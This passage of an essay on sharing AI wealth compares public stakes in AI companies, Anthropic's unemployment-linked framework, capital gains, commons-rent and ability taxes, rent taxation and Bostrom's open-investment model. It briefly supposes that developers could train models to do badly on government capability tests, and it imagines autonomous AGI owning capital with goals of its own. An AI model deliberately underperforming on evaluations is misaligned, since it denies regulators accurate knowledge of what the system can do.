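The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) describes a proposal, reported by the Financial Times, in which OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund and other American developers would do the same. The report named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, but none commented. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Altman's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

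The table applies the bill's 5 per cent payout to each stake.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per American | Per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $43 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 | $4.30 |
| 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 | $0.26 |

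A company can make a gift without deciding who deserves what, and no one, including OpenAI, has based the 5 per cent figure on an estimate of the public's contribution. Part of the gift would come from a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI issued new shares for the government, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth, including the foundation's. If the foundation still owned 26 per cent, it would lose about $11 billion at the March valuation.

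The offer came days after the government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a release. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favour. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals bribery. They expect the stakes to carry no votes, and warn that this administration or the next could cancel them without asking the public.

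The objection about conflicts of interest also applies to Sanders's plan, since a larger stake gives the government more to lose. It applies more strongly to a private deal, because the company can choose when to make the offer and what to ask for in return. Government stakes can make money. The United States took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and by July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent, though chip shares in general had also risen sharply. An existing law covered the Intel deal, whereas a stake in the AI laboratories would probably need an act of Congress.

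### Anthropic's and Amodei's proposals

The summary of Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position when it describes the company as a supporter of national wealth funds with stakes in AI. It cites an earlier list of ideas that Anthropic said did not necessarily represent its positions.

In June 2026 Anthropic published its own framework, which ties each policy to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). At about 5 per cent, close to normal, it proposes giving more Americans investment accounts like those the government now opens for newborns, and letting AI companies' shares go into them. At about 10 per cent, it proposes extending unemployment benefits. Anthropic would look for new taxes only if unemployment passed its historical peaks. The candidates are a higher capital gains tax, a broad tax on consumption, and charges on AI use measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, but the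 company says it is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them.

The accounts have to start early because they grow slowly. At a 7 per cent return, $1,000 becomes about $3,900 in twenty years. As Anthropic admits, that may help a child born this year but not a clerk who loses her job next year.

Under this framework, people have a claim to the money because they have lost their livelihoods, whether or not they contributed to AI. This reasoning fits an argument from the general good better than one from desert. If most people kept their jobs at lower pay, AI companies could become enormously rich and the main trigger for new taxes would never be met. Anthropic says that governments should also watch wages and labour's share of income, but it sets no threshold for either.

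Anthropic writes that it is willing to pay its fair share. According to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it has so far committed $350 million, about a day and a half of its revenue, to economic research and a fellowship programme.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is slightly more definite. In an essay with the same title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for work. He expects growth to be so fast that sharing the gains will be harder than producing them.

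Unlike Sanders's tax, a capital gains tax distinguishes early owners from late ones. At a share price of $122, a person who bought at $83 has a gain of $39 a share, while almost all of a founder's stake is gain. But the United States taxes gains only when an owner sells. A founder who sold $280 million of shares would owe about $67 million at the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent, and nothing on the $29 billion still unsold. Shares the founder gave to charity would escape the tax, and heirs would owe nothing on gains made before the founder's death. A higher rate would raise little from the largest AI fortunes unless Congress changed those rules too.

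Congress has not passed Sanders's bill, which lapses when the session ends on 3 January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again. The new Congress would be more receptive, because Democrats won both houses in November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects AI to top its agenda. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Trump has said he likes the idea of public ownership, but he and Altman have favoured a voluntary version. A law that set common terms for smaller stakes would therefore have a better chance than Sanders's 50 per cent tax.

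### Taxes designed to follow contribution

Vincent's proposal, a presumptive commons-rent tax, directly targets the value that companies take from shared data. He would presume that any very capable AI system gets much of its value from the commons, such as Wikipedia, public code and ordinary web pages, unless the company proves otherwise.

In his example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents, and the law presumes that half of this came from the commons, so the tax base is $5 billion. If the company shows that half of the data behind the system's abilities came from licensed or similarly governed sources, the base falls to $2.5 billion.

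To prove this, a company would list its data sources, show how it acquired each one and how much it used, and train models on different mixtures of data to see which sources mattered. Independent auditors would check the results. Data produced by another AI would count according to what that AI had learned from, so a company could not avoid the tax by training one model on text written by another.

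The tax would improve the bargaining position of people who own data, because a company could reduce its tax by licensing their work. At a rate of 40 per cent, licences that cut the tax base by $2.5 billion would save the company $1 billion a year, so it could pay data owners up to that amount without losing money. At present, it may be able to copy the same text for free. But most of the licence fees would go to publishers and others with large collections to sell, and the writers of scattered blog posts would depend on how the government used the remaining tax revenue.

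The weak point in Vincent's proposal is the presumption, which he would make stronger for more capable systems. A system can also become more capable because its developer invented a better training method, and the company would then face a heavier burden of proof even though it had contributed more. A fair version would have to accept evidence about methods and computing power as well as data, but nobody yet knows how to measure how much each contributes.

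Mulligan, who used the Shapley value to argue that AI companies deserve only part of their income, proposes collecting the rest with a tax on ability. The idea comes from the taxation of people, where an income tax can discourage work. A surgeon who pays 40 per cent of her income in tax may decide not to do an extra operation. A fixed tax based on how much she is able to earn would not discourage her, because she would keep every dollar from the extra operation. Governments cannot levy such a tax because they cannot observe people's ability, and a talented surgeon could pretend to be a mediocre one.

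Mulligan argues that AI systems are different because their ability can be observed. Suppose three systems could earn profits of $10 billion, $4 billion and $3 billion a year. The government tests them and charges the owners $7 billion, $1 billion and nothing. Each owner keeps $3 billion, and none has a reason to use its system less, because the charge doesn't depend on use. In Mulligan's model, the more profitable systems likewise end up with the same profit after the charge.

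The result is about how much companies use existing systems. Surgeons are born with some of their ability, but developers have to pay for all of a model's ability. If the best system in the example cost $5 billion more to train than the worst, and both left their owners with $3 billion, nobody would train the best one. The tax would need to let developers recover those costs. Developers might also train their models to do badly on the government's tests.

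A common level of profit also seems to conflict with Mulligan's own view of desert. If one company contributed 60 per cent of its model's value and another only 20 per cent, the first deserves more, but both would keep the same profit. The tax may be an efficient way to raise money, but it wouldn't give each company what it deserves by the Shapley value.

### Taxing rents, consumption and AGI itself

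Korinek and Lockwood ask which taxes do the least damage, not what anyone deserves. The most important distinction for them is between economic rents and the normal return to capital, which is the return needed to attract the investment. Governments could in theory tax rents at nearly 100 per cent without discouraging investment. Rents are also the income that Mulligan thinks nobody deserves.

One way to tax only rents is to let companies deduct the full amount of an investment immediately. Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent and a company invests $1 billion. The deduction saves it $500 million in tax, so its owners put in only $500 million. If the project later pays $10 billion, the government takes half and the owners keep $5 billion. That is ten times their money, the same multiple they would get without the tax. If the project fails, the government and the owners each lose $500 million.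 The government in effect buys half the project at cost, whereas Sanders's bill would give it half for free.

This works only if the government also pays companies that have no profits to deduct from, including those that fail. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that this is hard to arrange. They add that a huge return may look like rent in hindsight when it was really payment for taking a risk. A tax on gains with no relief for losses would discourage the long-shot investments that early AI companies needed.

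They prefer taxes on consumption while AI is replacing workers but people still do most of the consuming, because taxes on wages would raise less as wages shrank. They think a charge on AI tokens makes sense when people use AI for themselves, but not when a hospital uses it to read scans, because taxing tools makes production more expensive. The charges on computing power on Anthropic's list would have the same problem at this stage. A consumption tax also doesn't reach a fortune that its owner keeps invested and uses for influence, which matters for founding shares.

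Their last stage is stranger. Autonomous AGI systems own the capital and spend part of what they produce on goals of their own, so that neither wages nor human spending captures much of the economy. Suppose the AI's capital, after its own spending, grows by a factor G each year, the government takes a fraction τ of the total, and people live on the proceeds. A higher τ gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, and people value wellbeing next year β times as much as wellbeing now, the best rate is the one that maximises

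ln τ / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)².

The best annual tax rate is τ = 1 − β, where β is the discount factor. With β at 0.96, the government should take 4 per cent a year of everything the AI has, however fast it grows. If extra income loses its value more quickly as people get richer, and the AI's capital would grow by 20 per cent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 per cent. For comparison, a 5 per cent payout from half the shares takes 2.5 per cent of the companies' value each year. Developers do not appear in the calculation, because by then no human owns the AI.

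Growiec and colleagues disagree with the emphasis on consumption. They argue that once AI can do all essential work, the scarce input is the physical capital it runs on, such as chips and robots, and nearly all income goes to the owners of that capital. They conclude that only policies that spread this ownership, or tax it and share the proceeds, are likely to reduce inequality for long. They deliberately leave out how people decide to save, but Korinek and Lockwood find that most of the harm from taxing capital comes through its effect on those decisions. The two papers therefore disagree more about how much slower growth is worth accepting for more equality than about the facts.

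If Growiec and colleagues are right about chips and robots, a public fund limited to the leading AI developers, as Altman suggests, could miss most of the wealth. Sanders's broader definition includes data centres and robotics.

### Leaving ownership with investors

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, sets out in full the plan that Wei Dai criticised. AI companies would stay in private hands, and investors everywhere could buy shares in them. Governments would still regulate what the companies build and sell, and tax their profits. Bostrom points out that the United States already has a great deal of control over weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin, usually without owning any of their shares.

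He gives three reasons for the plan. Property law is old and well tested, and may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership gives powerful people at home and abroad a reason to protect the companies, and gives rival countries something to gain from American success. And the plan is close enough to what exists now that it could happen.

Bostrom also argues that ownership by shareholders around the world would be more equal than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. World share ownership has a Gini of about 0.90 to 0.92. If only Americans owned an AGI project, in equal shares, the figure would be 0.96, because almost 96 per cent of the world's people would own none of it.

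This is a good reply to full nationalisation but a weaker one to the other plans. If investors kept half of the companies and the other half belonged equally to everyone on Earth, the Gini coefficient of ownership would fall to about 0.46. If the second half belonged equally to Americans instead, the coefficient would be at most 0.94, and probably lower because many Americans own few shares now. Bostrom's estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 is also for shares in general, and Growiec and colleagues note that ownership of technology start-ups is more concentrated. The Anthropic founders' 9 per cent stake is an example.

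Anthropic's listing has opened share ownership to the public, as Bostrom favours, but only after the company's value had risen 1,500-fold. More people can now benefit from later gains, but the earliest owners keep the windfall that Dai objected to. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for poor people who cannot afford them, but 1 per cent of Anthropic would cost about $22 billion, more than Malawi produces in a year.

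Critics also doubt that any government could keep its promise to leave the companies alone. China restricts foreign investors, and a future American president could break a predecessor's pledge. Bostrom replies that his model is just as desirable even though this makes it less likely to happen, and that foreigners still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds.

He has also suggested ways to make seizure harder. Companies could put data centres in many countries. A group of foreign governments could hold digital keys, and the American data centres would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. Governments would pledge not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes, but they could still charge ordinary taxes.

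These protections would help investors who fear a sudden change in the rules and might calm rival governments. But they would also protect the present division of shares before anyone has shown that it is fair. Bostrom considers it an advantage that political and economic elites who own shares would oppose confiscation. Those elites would also have strong reasons to oppose a large but fair tax and to call it confiscation.
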